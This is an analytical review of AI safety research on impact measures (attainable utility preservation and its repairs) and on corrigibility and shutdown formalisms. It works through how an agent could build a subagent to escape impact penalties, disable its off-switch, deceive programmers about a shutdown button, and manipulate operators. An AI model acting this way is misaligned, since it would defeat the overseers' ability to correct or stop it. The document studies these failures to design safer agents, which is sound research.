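Under the inaction baseline, the comparison value stays at 0.430 however long the agent stands still. If the penalty applies only to gains, the agent can't come closer than 8 squares to the red button without being penalized. It therefore takes a winding 28-turn route to the blue button, for a discounted reward of 0.9²⁸, or 0.052. A subagent could go directly to the blue button in 9 turns. If building the subagent takes 5 turns, the reward is 0.9¹⁴, or 0.229.

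The direct route takes the subagent past the red button, which the subagent could reach in one move. But the penalty depends on what the agent itself could bring about, and the agent is still 8 squares away. The exploit works only if the agent gives up control of the subagent. If the agent could order the subagent onto the red button and expect it to obey, the agent's own auxiliary value would rise to 0.9 and its penalty would be 0.470.

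The subagent also can't step on the red button. If it were heading there, the agent could earn the auxiliary reward just by waiting, so the agent's auxiliary value would rise towards 1. The rule has weakened from "do not become able to press the red button" to "do not press it". In the world with teleporters, the subagent may learn to teleport as long as it never uses teleportation to reach the red button.

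Penalties on losing abilities are harder to evade with a subagent. If the agent had to give its own legs to the subagent, it could no longer walk to the red button and would be penalized for losing that ability. Armstrong concluded that relative reachability, which penalizes only losses, still works against subagents under the inaction baseline, while AUP mostly does not.

An obvious repair is to count the subagent's abilities too, but then the designer has to define "subagent". Armstrong pointed out that the agent could send a boulder rolling past the red button, and it makes no sense to ask what would happen if the boulder decided to turn. The stepwise baseline lets the subagent escape the penalty completely, but AUP had adopted it to prevent the agent from rescuing a vase and then breaking it, and returning to the inaction baseline brings that behavior back.

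### Looking further ahead

Both research teams had already changed their measures to deal with delayed effects. Suppose the operators will switch the agent off after two steps unless it disables the switch, and the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. With γ = 0.996, the auxiliary value is 250 if the agent disables the switch immediately and 249 if it does nothing on this step, because it could still disable the switch on the next one. The penalty is only the difference, 1, even though disabling the switch prevents a permanent shutdown.

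A rollout corrects this by simulating several more steps of inaction in both cases. The agent is still running in one simulated future and off in the other, so the penalty is large.

Krakovna argued that rollouts would also catch the subagent. In comments on Armstrong's post *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, she noted that a rollout includes whatever the subagent does while the agent stands still. The designer could choose auxiliary goals that any active subagent would affect. For example, one goal might reward every state except the one before the subagent existed. The measure would then penalize the agent for the subagent's effects when the agent created it, and the designer would not have to define "subagent".

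Armstrong replied that rollouts in effect replace the stepwise baseline with an inaction baseline that starts when the agent creates the subagent. The subagent would face some restrictions but could still gain power. He added that creating it would have to carry a larger penalty than every useful alternative. A subagent could fine-tune the auxiliary values much more precisely than an ordinary action could, so building one might be the way to get anything done with the smallest penalty.

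Krakovna agreed that the comparison mattered and described another reason an agent might want a subagent. On a winding road, doing nothing always leads to a crash, so stepwise rollouts penalize a driver for every turn of the wheel. An inaction baseline would not penalize those turns. She considered this a general flaw in rollouts that needed fixing.

Rollouts in which the agent follows an imagined plan instead of doing nothing are weaker. The subagent can behave well as long as the agent follows that plan and do as it likes once the agent departs from it, which happens almost at once because the agent actually does nothing. Readers could use the formula to check this counterexample as well as the proposal. A reader called Gurkenglas found a mistake in Armstrong's first version of the trick, and Armstrong rewrote it.

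### Penalising the agent for getting better at its own goal

Turner published a larger repair on 27 February 2020, three days after Armstrong's illustrated post, and said that it should rule out tricks like Armstrong's. He replaced the auxiliary goals with the agent's own task and penalized the agent for becoming better able to achieve it. He reasoned that agents gain power to do better at their own goals, so this penalty would remove the motive. If the auxiliary goal was to reach a red button, an agent might keep its ability to do that constant while its real power grew. But if a subagent held down the agent's ability to do its own task, the agent would get less of what it wanted.

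The new penalty was

λ × max(*V*(after *a*) − *V*(after ∅), 0) / (*V*(*s*) − *Q*(*s*, ∅))

*V* is the reward the agent could expect from pursuing its task as well as possible, and *Q*(*s*, ∅) is the same quantity if it first paused for one step. The numerator counts only gains in ability, and it leaves out the reward from the action itself so that the agent can still benefit from doing its task. The denominator is the expected reward lost by pausing, which keeps the penalty from shrinking as the agent becomes more powerful. Even without rollouts, the revised formula let the agent disable the off-switch only when λ was 0.125 or less, whereas the original let it do so whenever λ was 1 or less.

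Armstrong's objection still held, and Turner included it at the end of the same post. Suppose the agent can finish building a subagent in 3 turns, and the subagent then needs 5 turns to complete the task. If the agent finishes on time, it programs the subagent to wait one turn before starting. If the agent pauses once and finishes in 4 turns, the subagent starts immediately. The task takes 9 turns either way, so continuing is worth as much as pausing and the penalty is zero. Once the subagent exists, the agent does nothing and incurs no further penalty.

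Turner credited this trick to another commenter, Ofer. A comment on the 2018 post in which Turner, as TurnTrout, introduced AUP had already described a similar device. In that example, an agent has a 100-step plan for seizing control. It first builds a machine that delays it by one step whenever it acts instead of pausing, so each step of the plan looks no better than doing nothing. Another comment on that post described a helper that pursues the agent's real goal but would switch to an auxiliary goal if the agent asked.

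The 2018 version included a defence against such tricks, called intent verification, which imposed a prohibitive penalty on any action that didn't leave the agent better able to pursue its goal than doing nothing would. Armstrong objected that honest caution also involves such actions. A robot that takes care not to hurt a baby while making coffee makes the coffee less efficiently, so the rule couldn't distinguish careful plans from deceptive ones. Another commenter worked out that in a fully predictable world the rule would make the agent wait until the last possible moment to act. Turner agreed, but expected such worlds to be rare. *Conservative Agency* left the rule out of its formula.

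The 2018 post also contained a theorem, which Turner called "no free attainable utility". According to the theorem, an action that changes the agent's ability to achieve its own goal must also change its ability to achieve some other goal. One reader objected that the proof relied on an undefined term. Even if the theorem is correct, it doesn't specify how large the second change must be or guarantee that the designer's auxiliary set includes the other goal, so the agent's penalty could still be very small.

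The 2020 repair also made the penalty miss some damage that the original auxiliary goals could have covered. Krakovna imagined an AI system that designs viruses in a laboratory. The new formula would penalize the system for reading biology textbooks, which make it better at its job, but not for letting a virus escape and cause a pandemic, unless the pandemic helped it design more viruses.

### Applying the repair test

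The delay trick meets the condition that a critic must describe a flaw before the repair, because commenters had described it by 2018 and it still worked against the formula of February 2020. Rollouts limited the subagent but did not stop it from gaining power.

Armstrong explained that the problem recurs because each penalty depends on what the agent could do in the future, and an agent can restrict its own future actions. A subagent is only a convenient way to do that. If the agent could stop itself from turning while it walked, it could walk past the red button without ever becoming able to press it, and would incur no penalty.

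Turner broadly agreed with this diagnosis but didn't think the problem doomed AUP. He wrote that people had announced fatal problems before, and that these had usually turned out to be fixable design choices. He accepted that the lack of a solution to this one was some evidence, though not strong evidence, that it was harder than the others.

Armstrong's explanation is more persuasive because it predicts which repairs will fail. Replacing the red button with the agent's own task changes which ability the formula measures, but the formula still measures an ability of the agent. A measure that doesn't depend on the agent's abilities should do better, and twenty billion questions does. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* had suggested this method, which compares the world with the inaction baseline on a huge list of facts. Those facts change in the same way whether the agent or a subagent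 causes the change, so the agent gains nothing by building a subagent. Under the stepwise baseline even this measure fails, because when the agent does nothing, the two worlds being compared are the same.

The repair test therefore counts against measuring impact by the agent's own abilities, but not against impact measures in general. But AUP was attractive because designers didn't have to list what matters. "Twenty billion questions" requires such a list, and Armstrong expected that a very rich list would probably leave the agent unable to do anything.

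Critics derived these exploits from the formula without running experiments. Turner suggested that somebody implement Armstrong's gridworld, and Krakovna believed that Armstrong was working on it. The argument shows that an agent that builds a subagent gets the highest score under the formula, but not that a trained system would discover the plan.

### Impact measures in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the stepwise baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) describes an agent that imagines the consequences of its actions and is penalized for harmful ones. The paper adopts the baseline partly because it assigns no penalty to doing nothing, the same property that Armstrong's subagent depends on. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) objects that existing impact measures require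 an agent to observe the state of its surroundings, which is feasible in a gridworld but not in the open-ended settings where advanced agents work.

Newer experiments with language models use more specific penalties. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents ask one another for favours, some of which would harm a team that isn't present. A penalty on that harm reduced it from 43.9% to 24.1% of the harmful requests, but the share of all favours granted also fell from 77.5% to 70.5%, so part of the improvement came from helping less. With automatic reports of the errors that earlier edits had caused, by contrast, agents could keep granting favours but chose safer ways to do so. The penalty worked because the researchers already knew which harm to look for, whereas AUP was meant for harms that nobody had listed. *HarvestBench* (2026) tests for an unlisted harm without a penalty formula,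 by measuring whether an agent will spend fuel to avoid killing animals that its instructions never mention.

Overman and Bayati's 2026 method is the closest descendant of AUP. They name three limits of the original: the designer must calculate the best achievable reward for every auxiliary goal, has no principled way to choose λ, and gets no guarantee about how often the agent will do harm. Their version keeps the form of the penalty, Σᵢ |*q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*₀)|, but each *q*ᵢ is now a score from an overseer, such as a smaller language model or a simple safety check. The action *a*₀ is a cautious default, such as doing nothing or deferring to a person.

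After each action the agent takes, the weight λ changes by η(ℓ − α), where ℓ is the harm observed, α is the rate of harm the user will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. If α is 5%, one clear violation raises λ by 0.95η and each safe action lowers it by 0.05η, so 19 safe actions cancel one violation. Overman and Bayati proved that the long-run rate of harm then stays at or below α, even if an adversary chooses the situations. In tests on software tasks, weaker overseers restrained a stronger agent that was trying to cause harm. In text-based games, the method substantially reduced ethical violations while the agent kept earning reward. The measured rates of harm closely matched the targets.

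This design removes part of Armstrong's exploit. The scores no longer have to measure what the agent could do, so a subagent can't cancel the penalty by promising to preserve its maker's abilities, and an overseer can object directly to the subagent's construction. But the comparison still starts over at each step, and an agent that chooses the default action isn't penalized for machines it has already started. The guarantee depends on harm falling to an acceptable level if λ stays high enough for long enough. Overman and Bayati proved that a high λ makes the agent choose the default every time, but if a subagent were already at work, the harm would continue even while the agent did so.

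## What critics say when the same idea is put in words: impact measures

In February 2020, the same month as Armstrong's illustrated subagent, Turner also stated AUP without a formula. He had decided that his equation-filled 2018 post had failed to get the idea across. In the new version, drawn mostly as hand-lettered cartoons, he asks readers to imagine an agent that is rewarded for its task and penalized for how much it changes its own power, in the everyday sense of the word. Designers could tell such an agent to make paperclips or paint a car pink, "but don't gain power." Turner stressed that he was describing a concept, not any of his formulas.

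The concept depends on a conjecture. Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2020), had just proposed in *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* that badly chosen goals tend to lead to catastrophe because gaining power helps an agent achieve them. If that is true, an agent with no reason to gain power has little reason to do great harm, even if nobody has told it what people value. Such an agent, if built to make paperclips, would not build many factories or copy itself, but it would still make its existing production somewhat more efficient.

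Turner wrote that an idea can fail because the concept doesn't match what people want or because the execution doesn't match the concept. He thought this concept solved the problem of measuring impact, but that a gap remained between the concept and its execution. He also accepted that the rule would hold back well-meaning agents, since an agent needs power to stop someone else's dangerous AI system.

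### Change compared with what?

One reader started to object that an agent could do something catastrophic, such as killing someone, without becoming more powerful. The reader withdrew the objection after rereading and noticing that the penalty covers losses of power as well as gains. But switching an agent off reduces its power to zero, so an agent penalized for losing power would seem to have a reason to resist.

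The post can be read both ways because Turner defined the penalty by *changes* in power but summed up the rule as a ban on *gaining* it. The killing is a counterexample to the ban, and the shutdown is a counterexample to the penalty.

A reader of the 2018 formula had asked almost the same question, whether AUP would penalize an agent more for seizing control or for letting people shut it in a box. Turner could answer immediately because the formula compares each action with doing nothing. If the agent will end up in the box by default, it receives no penalty for going along and a large one for escaping. The shutdown objection arose because the phrase "change its power" leaves out this comparison.

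### Curing cancer without getting better at it

Turner sometimes used a shorter wording, in which the agent optimizes its objective "without becoming more able to optimize the objective". Rohin Shah said he didn't know what this meant. Optimizing for something means acting over time to produce as much of it as possible, and becoming more able to optimize for it means doing something now that allows more of it later. Nearly every plan with more than one step involves both. The closest meaning Shah could find was that the agent should take only actions that advance the objective immediately, which would make the agent useless.

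Turner replied with the example of a factory owner who tells a manager to make a lot of paperclips this month, but threatens to fire the manager for increasing production capacity or upgrading the machines. The manager can still plan ahead and prevent problems. Turner also contrasted an agent that makes ten paperclips a day with one that takes over the planet, and so could make millions, but still makes the same ten. He considered the difference a natural concept, separate from any formula for it.

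Shah answered that the factory example made sense only because Turner had named the two forbidden things. Even then, he was unsure whether the manager could repair a broken machine, buy a second factory, make people work longer hours or switch to a steel that caused fewer defects. He also asked what it would mean to optimize for curing cancer without becoming better able to cure it. Researchers who learn how a tumour grows become better at curing cancer, and it is hard to see how they could succeed otherwise. Turner called these good questions and put off answering them.

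Shah thought the concept would probably work if it was simply to keep the agent's power low. He rejected the other wording, even though Turner had treated the two phrases as descriptions of one idea.

The cancer question is more than an objection to vagueness. Shah said he was repeating in English an argument he had already made in mathematics against Turner's revised formula, which penalized an agent for getting better at its own task. He found the same flaw in both forms of the idea, a conflict between pursuing a goal competently and not becoming better at it. The prose didn't hide this flaw, but it left Turner free to reply that he had a sound concept in mind that nobody had yet defined precisely.

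Turner's posts did contain one definition that readers could apply, of impact as a change in how much an agent expects to be able to achieve. This definition allowed one reader to derive a counterexample. The reader pointed out that a perfect planner in a fully predictable world never has to revise its expectations, so nothing it does counts as impact, including gaining power. The reader added that nobody will build such an agent.

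### A missing scenario and a missing argument

Shah and Turner had already disagreed about what should count as evidence in 2018, in the comments on the post that introduced AUP. Shah doubted that an AUP agent could do anything useful. He pointed out that a penalty of 1.01 on every action would meet all but one of the requirements Turner had set for an impact measure. Goals in that version were worth at most 1, so an agent with this penalty would never act. Turner pointed to the requirement it failed, that a measure should reflect a natural category rather than an arbitrary rule. Shah replied that naturalness is a matter of taste, whereas it is a fact that the constant penalty is bad.

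Shah then described how their disagreements usually went. He would say that some part of the formula seemed strange and give an example. Turner would say that another part handled the example. Shah would see no reason to think that part captured the underlying concept, and Turner would reply that nobody had found a scenario where anything went wrong. But Shah wrote that if the formula doesn't capture the concept, he wouldn't be surprised if such a scenario existed.

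Shah objected that the formula did not match the concept, but he did not describe a way to exploit the mismatch. Turner could change Shah's mind by showing that, in all possible cases, either the formula does everything the concept would do or the concept doesn't matter. Shah said that a failure to think of counterexamples was unlikely to persuade him, because he had usually tried to find one himself and failed.

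Turner asked for a more specific objection. He wrote that nobody had yet named a goal that AUP couldn't pursue in a low-impact way; critics had only shown that it rules out certain methods of reaching certain goals. He had worked on the formula for two months and doubted he had spent even five minutes making it less restrictive. He pointed to earlier problems that had been solved, as he later would over the subagent, and distrusted general arguments that the remaining ones couldn't be solved. He didn't claim that AUP was already safe for very capable systems.

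Shah and Turner each asked for the evidence that would change his mind. Shah wanted a general argument that the formula captures the concept, and Turner wanted a specific goal that AUP couldn't handle. A claim that the method is safe covers every case, so one failure refutes it, but failing to find one doesn't prove it. This favours Shah, especially since a capable agent would search for exploits much harder than the readers of a post would. However, the claim that no impact measure can work is just as general, and a single working measure would refute it, which is why Turner wanted time to improve the formula.

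Turner's challenge was also harder to meet than it looked. To show that AUP can't pursue some goal in a low-impact way, a critic has to rule out every low-impact plan for reaching it, including plans nobody has thought of. Shah tentatively proposed the goal of designing a robot to care for elderly people. He suspected either that AUP would prevent the agent from producing the design, or that some goal and plan would get past the penalty and cause a catastrophe, though he couldn't demonstrate either. In the second case, for example, people might learn enough from the robot's design to build a dangerous AI system.

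Shah and Turner made faster progress where the formula gave a definite answer. Shah complained that the formula couldn't represent a goal such as doing exactly five jumping jacks in all of history. It scores each auxiliary goal only on what happens from now on, so an agent that has already done five appears to have all five still to do. Turner suggested thinking of each auxiliary goal as belonging to an alien who has just arrived, so that jumping jacks done earlier don't count toward it. This largely satisfied Shah.

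Another commenter imagined a penalty that measures, among other things, an agent's ability to beat a friend at online Go. The agent secretly replaces the friend with a simple program that plays under the friend's name. The agent can no longer beat the friend, but the penalty doesn't register the loss. Turner at first defended the formula, then traced the problem to a time step missing from the calculation and said he would fix it.

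### Value-free, safe and useful

Shah's broader claim was that no impact measure can be at once objective (independent of human values), safe (able to prevent every catastrophic plan) and useful (the agent can still do worthwhile things). A measure that doesn't depend on human values has to treat a large beneficial change and an equally large harmful one alike, so a penalty strict enough to prevent the harmful change also prevents the beneficial one.

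Shah said he hadn't proved this and that his argument wasn't strong enough to convince most people. After Turner warned him about claims that cover every possible measure, Shah restated his claim as a demand that anyone proposing a new measure explain why the argument doesn't apply to it.

Turner argued that an AUP agent would care about human approval without being taught human values. People may switch off an agent whose behaviour they dislike, which would affect everything it could achieve, so the agent would tend to choose actions people approve of. Shah thought this helped but saw two remaining problems. An agent that knew people wanted it to deflect an asteroid still couldn't do so if the penalty was too large. And the more the design relied on approval, the less independent of human values it became. Turner replied that nobody would have to give the agent any information about those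 values.

Turner later suggested, with low confidence, that a designer might be able to have only two of three things: an agent with large effects, no need to specify how the agent represents the world, and few assumptions about human values. He placed AUP among the designs that give up large effects. He thus came close to conceding that a safe, value-free agent will have limited uses, though such an agent could still be worth building.

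### Seven reasons for pessimism

In 2019 Turner asked other researchers for their best reasons to doubt that work on impact measures would help. He promised not to argue back in the post itself, so that people would explain their intuitions. Seven people posted answers. Their answers are grouped below by main point, with an attack on an unproved assumption counted as a premise objection.

| Answer by | Main objection | Type |
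|---|---|---|
| Abram Demski | A strong agent will exploit any small error in the penalty | Mismatch |
| Daniel Filan | Running any important program greatly alters the physical world | Mismatch |
| Wei Dai | Harmful side effects are too complex to capture | Mismatch |
| Victoria Krakovna | Details nobody cares about would dominate the measure | Mismatch |
| avturchin | Effects that look small now can prove large later | Mismatch |
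| Vaniver | Measuring impact can't be separated from the rest of alignment | Premise |
| Ofer | No measure can be value-free, safe and useful | Premise |

Five of the seven objections are mismatch objections and two are premise objections. None is mainly an exploit or a vagueness objection, though Turner's question quoted an earlier vagueness objection from Christiano, who asked what "low impact" means when an AI system is supposed to help people through a rapidly changing world.

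Filan, who later interviewed Turner on AXRP, illustrated the mismatch with the effects of running a computer. The computer gives off heat, which moves air molecules and eventually changes the weather. People wait for programs to finish, so they meet different people and have different children. Measured by physical change, nearly everything an AI system does has a huge impact. Filan suspected that excluding the irrelevant changes would require almost as much human input as learning people's values directly.

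Krakovna described how an AI system could exploit the same problem. People ignore effects that they can't easily predict, so a designer might exempt those effects from the penalty. An AI system that can predict them could then deliberately cause harm through long chains of small causes. Vaniver's answer also led to a counterexample, in which an agent's goal greatly overvalues some outcome. Even with a perfect measure of impact, the agent would accept an enormous penalty in exchange for a benefit that isn't real.

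None of the seven main objections depends on a detail of the AUP equation. Demski's applies to any imperfect formula for impact, and Vaniver's would apply even to a perfect one. The objections of Filan, Dai, Krakovna and Ofer apply to any formula that leaves out human values, and Avturchin's applies to any that does not extend to the distant future. By contrast, critics who worked from the equation found exploits that depended on the choice of baseline or on which abilities the designer measured. But Turner had asked for reasons to doubt a whole line of research, and a question like that tends to get general answers whatever form the proposal takes.

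The force of an objection also depends on what the impact measure is for. *Four ways an impact measure could help alignment* explains that a designer could use one to keep a roughly correct goal from being pushed to extremes, to make tests of a dangerous system safer, or to limit an early system with a narrow task. Dai's complaint that an AUP agent couldn't safely be told to invent a better widget is a serious objection to using AUP in a general-purpose assistant, but it hardly matters for a test environment.

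Turner replied that most critics had misunderstood AUP as a measure of change in the world, when it measures change in what the agent can do. An agent that rearranged stars nobody can ever reach would change the world enormously but barely change its own abilities. Filan said that the method shouldn't then be called an impact measure. Krakovna listed five of Turner's phrases that she couldn't interpret, including "AUP is not about state" and "overfitting the environment". She thought the problem was vague language rather than missing ideas, and that more precise language would help.

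Krakovna's objection about vagueness was to Turner's prose, not his formula. After Shah explained the idea to her, she restated it precisely. If the agent's picture of the world distinguishes blue vases from green ones, a randomly chosen auxiliary goal may reward only the blue ones, and the penalty will then depend on colour, which nobody cares about. The penalty is independent of how the agent represents the world only if it is defined on the coarsest picture that still includes everything people value. Her restatement revealed a dependence on human values that the slogan had obscured.

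### The bucket of water

*Reversible changes* (Armstrong, 2019) illustrates the same dependence without mathematics. A robot has to cross a shallow pool with a bucket of water at its edge. The fastest route is to run through the pool, kicking the bucket into it. The water in the bucket has a slightly different balance of salts from the water in the pool.

Whether the robot can undo this depends on what people care about. If they only want a bucket of water, it can refill the bucket from the pool. If someone balanced the salts in the water for an industrial process, restoring that balance takes a lot of work. If the water is from the last bath a woman's husband took before he died, the robot can't replace it. The robot can't avoid the problem by always going around the bucket. Almost every action does irreversible harm by the standards of some possible goal, so a robot that avoided all such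 harm would never move.

Turner objected that Armstrong had framed the problem wrongly, because AUP isn't meant to determine what matters to people or whether the robot can literally reverse an action. Turner added that kicking the bucket would affect most auxiliary goals anyway. Armstrong answered that the robot should sometimes kick it, and that only human preferences determine when.

In Krakovna's summary of the dispute, Turner and Armstrong agree if AUP uses information about human preferences to select its auxiliary goals. Without that information, AUP could give the same penalty for kicking a treasured bucket as for kicking a worthless one. Both praised the summary, though Turner said a deeper disagreement remained about what an impact measure is for.

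Two other commenters tried to distinguish the cases without asking what people value. Michael Cohen suggested that the penalty would rise with the cost of replacing the water, since a goal that needs the salt mixture loses roughly that much. Donald Hobson looked at later consequences. If the wrong salts would make a nuclear reactor explode, tipping the bucket affects an enormous amount of energy, so the robot should leave the bucket alone. Both suggestions protect the industrial water, but not the husband's bathwater, which is cheap to replace with chemically identical water and has no effect on any machine.

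The bathwater example shows that a value-free measure can't be relied on to protect everything people treasure, but such a measure might still detect a catastrophe. Losing the water would upset only the people who treasured it, whereas Turner wanted to prevent disasters, which usually leave traces that a measure like Hobson's could detect. Krakovna proposed giving more weight to the goals people care about, and inferring some of those preferences from how people have already arranged the world. She thought this would need much less information than learning all of their values. Armstrong agreed, since people with very different values can often agree on what counts as low impact.

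### Whether the words escaped the exploit

The cartoon version forbids Armstrong's subagent in its obvious form. Turner ruled out an agent that copies itself, and hardly anyone would accept that an agent gains no power by switching on a stronger machine to pursue its goal. The formula assigned no penalty for switching on such a machine, a flaw the prose statement doesn't share.

But the reader has to recognize the subagent as a gain in power, and the wording gives little help when the case is less obvious. One commenter asked about an agent that makes a weaker but less restricted copy of itself, or discovers that its paperclip machines can do other jobs. Turner replied that the penalty covers only the power an agent expects to gain, and left other details to later posts. So neither a critic nor Turner can show whether the verbal rule permits a subagent assembled through a series of innocent-looking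 steps.

Some rules stated in words are clear enough to exploit. One commenter objected to the simpler idea that an AI system should change the world as little as possible, pointing out that killing everyone and then shutting down would probably change it least. This exploit is easy to state without a formula because the idea ranks outcomes clearly enough. "Don't gain power" is vaguer, since it clearly rules out building a hundred factories but doesn't settle whether the system may repair a machine.

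Turner's attempts to make the rule exact are the best evidence about the cases it leaves unclear. When he defined gaining power as getting better at the agent's own task, the subagent counterexample returned, this time with a program that cancelled the gain. His definition of impact as a change in expectations implied that a perfect planner has no impact. Two failures don't rule out a better definition, and Turner may be right that a natural concept exists. But so far the rule has excluded the subagent only when a person judged what counts as power, and an agent following the rule would have to make that judgment itself.

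## How theorems move the dispute to their assumptions: corrigibility and shutdown

A rule like "don't gain power" requires someone to judge what counts as power. Soares and colleagues tried to leave less to judgment. They defined corrigibility in prose, reduced the definition to requirements for an agent with a shutdown button, and proved theorems about a formula meant to meet those requirements. Critics of later shutdown theorems have accepted the proofs and questioned the assumptions, mostly in ordinary prose.

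### From a definition to five requirements

The prose definition has four parts. A corrigible agent tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or switch it off. It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the damage. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds other agents.

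Soares and colleagues rejected some simple proposals without mathematics. One was to make the agent unsure of its goal, so that it would learn from people's reactions. Suppose the programmers tell such an agent to maximize everyone's internal satisfaction, expecting that they can stop it by expressing dissatisfaction. The agent would be unsure what satisfies people, but it would not doubt that satisfaction is the right goal. It would therefore have a reason to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and it would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to end the drugging.

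The theorems required a model simple enough to calculate with. In it, the agent acts once, someone presses the shutdown button or doesn't, and the agent acts again. The five requirements concern only this button, so they leave out parts of the definition of corrigibility. They don't require the agent to repair a broken button, and they allow it to lie to its programmers about anything that doesn't affect whether the button is pressed.

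Some philosophers also question the items on the list. In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson propose agents that want to be shut down, partly because if such an agent worked out how to escape control, it would switch itself off rather than harm people. Soares and colleagues had forbidden agents to cause their own shutdown because an agent might do so by manipulating people into pressing the shutdown button. Goldstein and Robinson argue that this problem is less serious than it seems.

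### Making an agent indifferent to its button

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI system at the slightest hint of defection. The system would have a reason to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. It would not have that reason if it didn't care whether the explosives went off.

The simplest way to make an agent indifferent to shutdown is to give it a fixed reward for shutting down, but the reward has to be exactly right. Suppose an agent expects 10 units of utility from continuing its task, and there is a 50% chance that the programmers will press the shutdown button. The agent can deceive them to change that chance to 10% or 90%, but the effort reduces the task's value to 9. The table gives the agent's expected utility in each case.

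| Reward for shutting down | No deception | Make a press unlikely | Make a press likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 8.3 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 30 | 20 | 11.1 | 27.9 |

With a shutdown reward of 2, the agent deceives the programmers to stay on, and with a reward of 30 it deceives them to get switched off. It is honest when the reward equals the value of the task. Soares and colleagues proved that for deceptive actions of this kind, there is always a reward low enough, or high enough, to make them worthwhile. A fixed reward also stops matching the task's value when the agent's prospects change. If the agent wins the lottery and now expects 1,000 units from continuing, a reward of 10 leaves it with a strong reason to prevent its shutdown.

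They therefore replaced the fixed reward with a correction term that adjusts itself:

*U* = *U*ₙ if nobody presses the button

*U* = *U*ₛ + *f*(*a*) if somebody presses it

*f*(*a*) = E[*U*ₙ | not pressed, *a*] − E[*U*ₛ | pressed, *a*]

*U*ₙ is the agent's normal goal, *U*ₛ rewards it for shutting down safely, *a* is its first action, and E is expected value. The first part of *f* gives the agent the utility it would have expected if nobody had pressed the button. The second part cancels the utility it expects from shutting down. The agent's expected utility is therefore E[*U*ₙ | not pressed, *a*] whether or not anyone presses the button.

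After a press, the agent can no longer affect *f*, so it does best by maximizing *U*ₛ, which means shutting down. Before a press, it behaves exactly like an ordinary agent that is certain nobody will press the button, and it won't give up any of its normal goal to change the chance of a press.

### Heavy machinery and a coin

That certainty causes problems, and Soares and colleagues gave two counterexamples to their own formula. In one, the agent writes software to control heavy machinery on a construction project. Suppose that software which ignores shutdown commands is worth 100 to the agent's normal goal, and software which obeys them is worth 99 because it takes slightly longer to write. If somebody presses the button, *U*ₛ is 0 if the machinery stops and −1,000 if it keeps running. The agent still writes the software that ignores commands, because the correction term grows with the penalty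 and cancels it. Here the term is 100 − (−1,000), or 1,100, so the agent expects 100 even after a press.

In the other counterexample, the agent earns 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. But it can build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads. Since the agent evaluates its actions as though the button will stay unpressed, it now expects 10. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might instead commit to doing something destructive after every bad outcome, so that people would press the button for it.

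| Requirement | Does the formula meet it? |
|---|---|
| Shut down when somebody presses the button | Yes |
| Do not prevent the pressing | No: the agent removes an arm that would press after heads |
| Do not cause the pressing | No: the agent builds an arm that presses after tails |
| Build only successors that obey the button | No: the agent lets the machinery ignore it |
| Otherwise pursue the normal goal | Yes, but as if nobody would ever press |

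The machinery example also exposed a conflict between two of the requirements. An agent that pursues its normal goal perfectly until the shutdown button is pressed will put no resources into making its machinery obedient. This conflict was in the prose from the start, but it was hidden until the attempt at a proof because the word "otherwise" doesn't specify how much of the normal goal the agent should give up to remain stoppable. Soares and colleagues asked how much that should be and had no answer. They noted that "at all costs" would be wrong too, since the agent might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

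They expected the coin problem to be fixable and the machinery problem to be harder. In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed a repair called causal indifference, in which the agent scores each plan in two imagined worlds, one where the button is pressed whatever the agent does and one where it is never pressed. An arm can't improve the coin's odds in either world, so the agent has no reason to build one. The agent does have a reason to build obedient machinery, because it raises the score in the world where the button is pressed. The designer still has to decide how heavily to weigh the shutdown score, which is another form of the unanswered question about tradeoffs.

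*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) gives a counterexample to the repaired version. The agent has no incentive to influence the shutdown button, but manipulating the operator happens to increase its ordinary reward. It therefore manipulates the operator, who as a side effect sometimes fails to request a shutdown they want. On average the operator ends up with −¼, which is worse than if the agent had shut down.

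By the repair test, the problems with the coin and the machinery were flaws in the formula, but the new problem is a flaw in the idea of indifference. An agent with no reason to mislead people about the button may still have no reason to keep them informed. Researchers still use the small model as a target. *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, for example, seeks an agent that responds to the button, doesn't want to manipulate it, and wants any agents it builds to behave the same way.

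### What happened to "attempt to manipulate"

According to the prose definition, a corrigible agent must not *attempt* to manipulate its programmers. Carey and Everitt point out that translating this directly would require a formal account of intent. Soares and colleagues wrote their requirements in terms of incentives instead, and Carey and Everitt wrote theirs in terms of behaviour. They call an agent **shutdown instructable** if it meets three conditions:

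- **Obedience:** the agent shuts down whenever the human requests it, including in situations where the human would not in fact have made the request.
- **Vigilance:** the agent ensures that the human requests shutdown whenever, given what the human knows, continuing would be worse than stopping.
- **Caution:** shutting the agent down does no harm on average, so the agent can't protect itself by becoming indispensable.

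They proved that an agent meeting all three conditions leaves the human no worse off, on average, than a neutral outcome.

The running example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. One version manipulates users into asking for the opposite of what they want, then does the opposite of what they ask. Because it shuts down at the right times, it satisfies a definition based only on results, but it violates the obedience condition. That condition matters if the users' values change and they simply want the chatbot to do what they ask, because the manipulative version would then fail them every time.

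But the three conditions permit some manipulation that the prose forbids. Carey and Everitt describe an agent that cures cancer while manipulating a person into giving it more computing power. Continuing is better overall than stopping, so even a vigilant human need not ask it to stop. They raised this mismatch objection against their own definition. Accepting the gap gave them a definition that others can test by watching the agent, without knowing how it works inside.

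Watching the agent may not be enough to detect manipulation. In an example from a comment on the post *What's hard about the shutdown problem*, an AI system that is supposed to make money for its owner persuades the government to pay a monthly stipend to everyone who runs such a system. This could be a legitimate way of earning money or a bribe to keep the owner from pressing the shutdown button, and the system's behaviour is the same either way. One suggestion in the discussion was to check whether the system's reasoning treated the lower chance of shutdown as an advantage. The prose definition distinguishes between the two cases but gives no method for determining which one has occurred.

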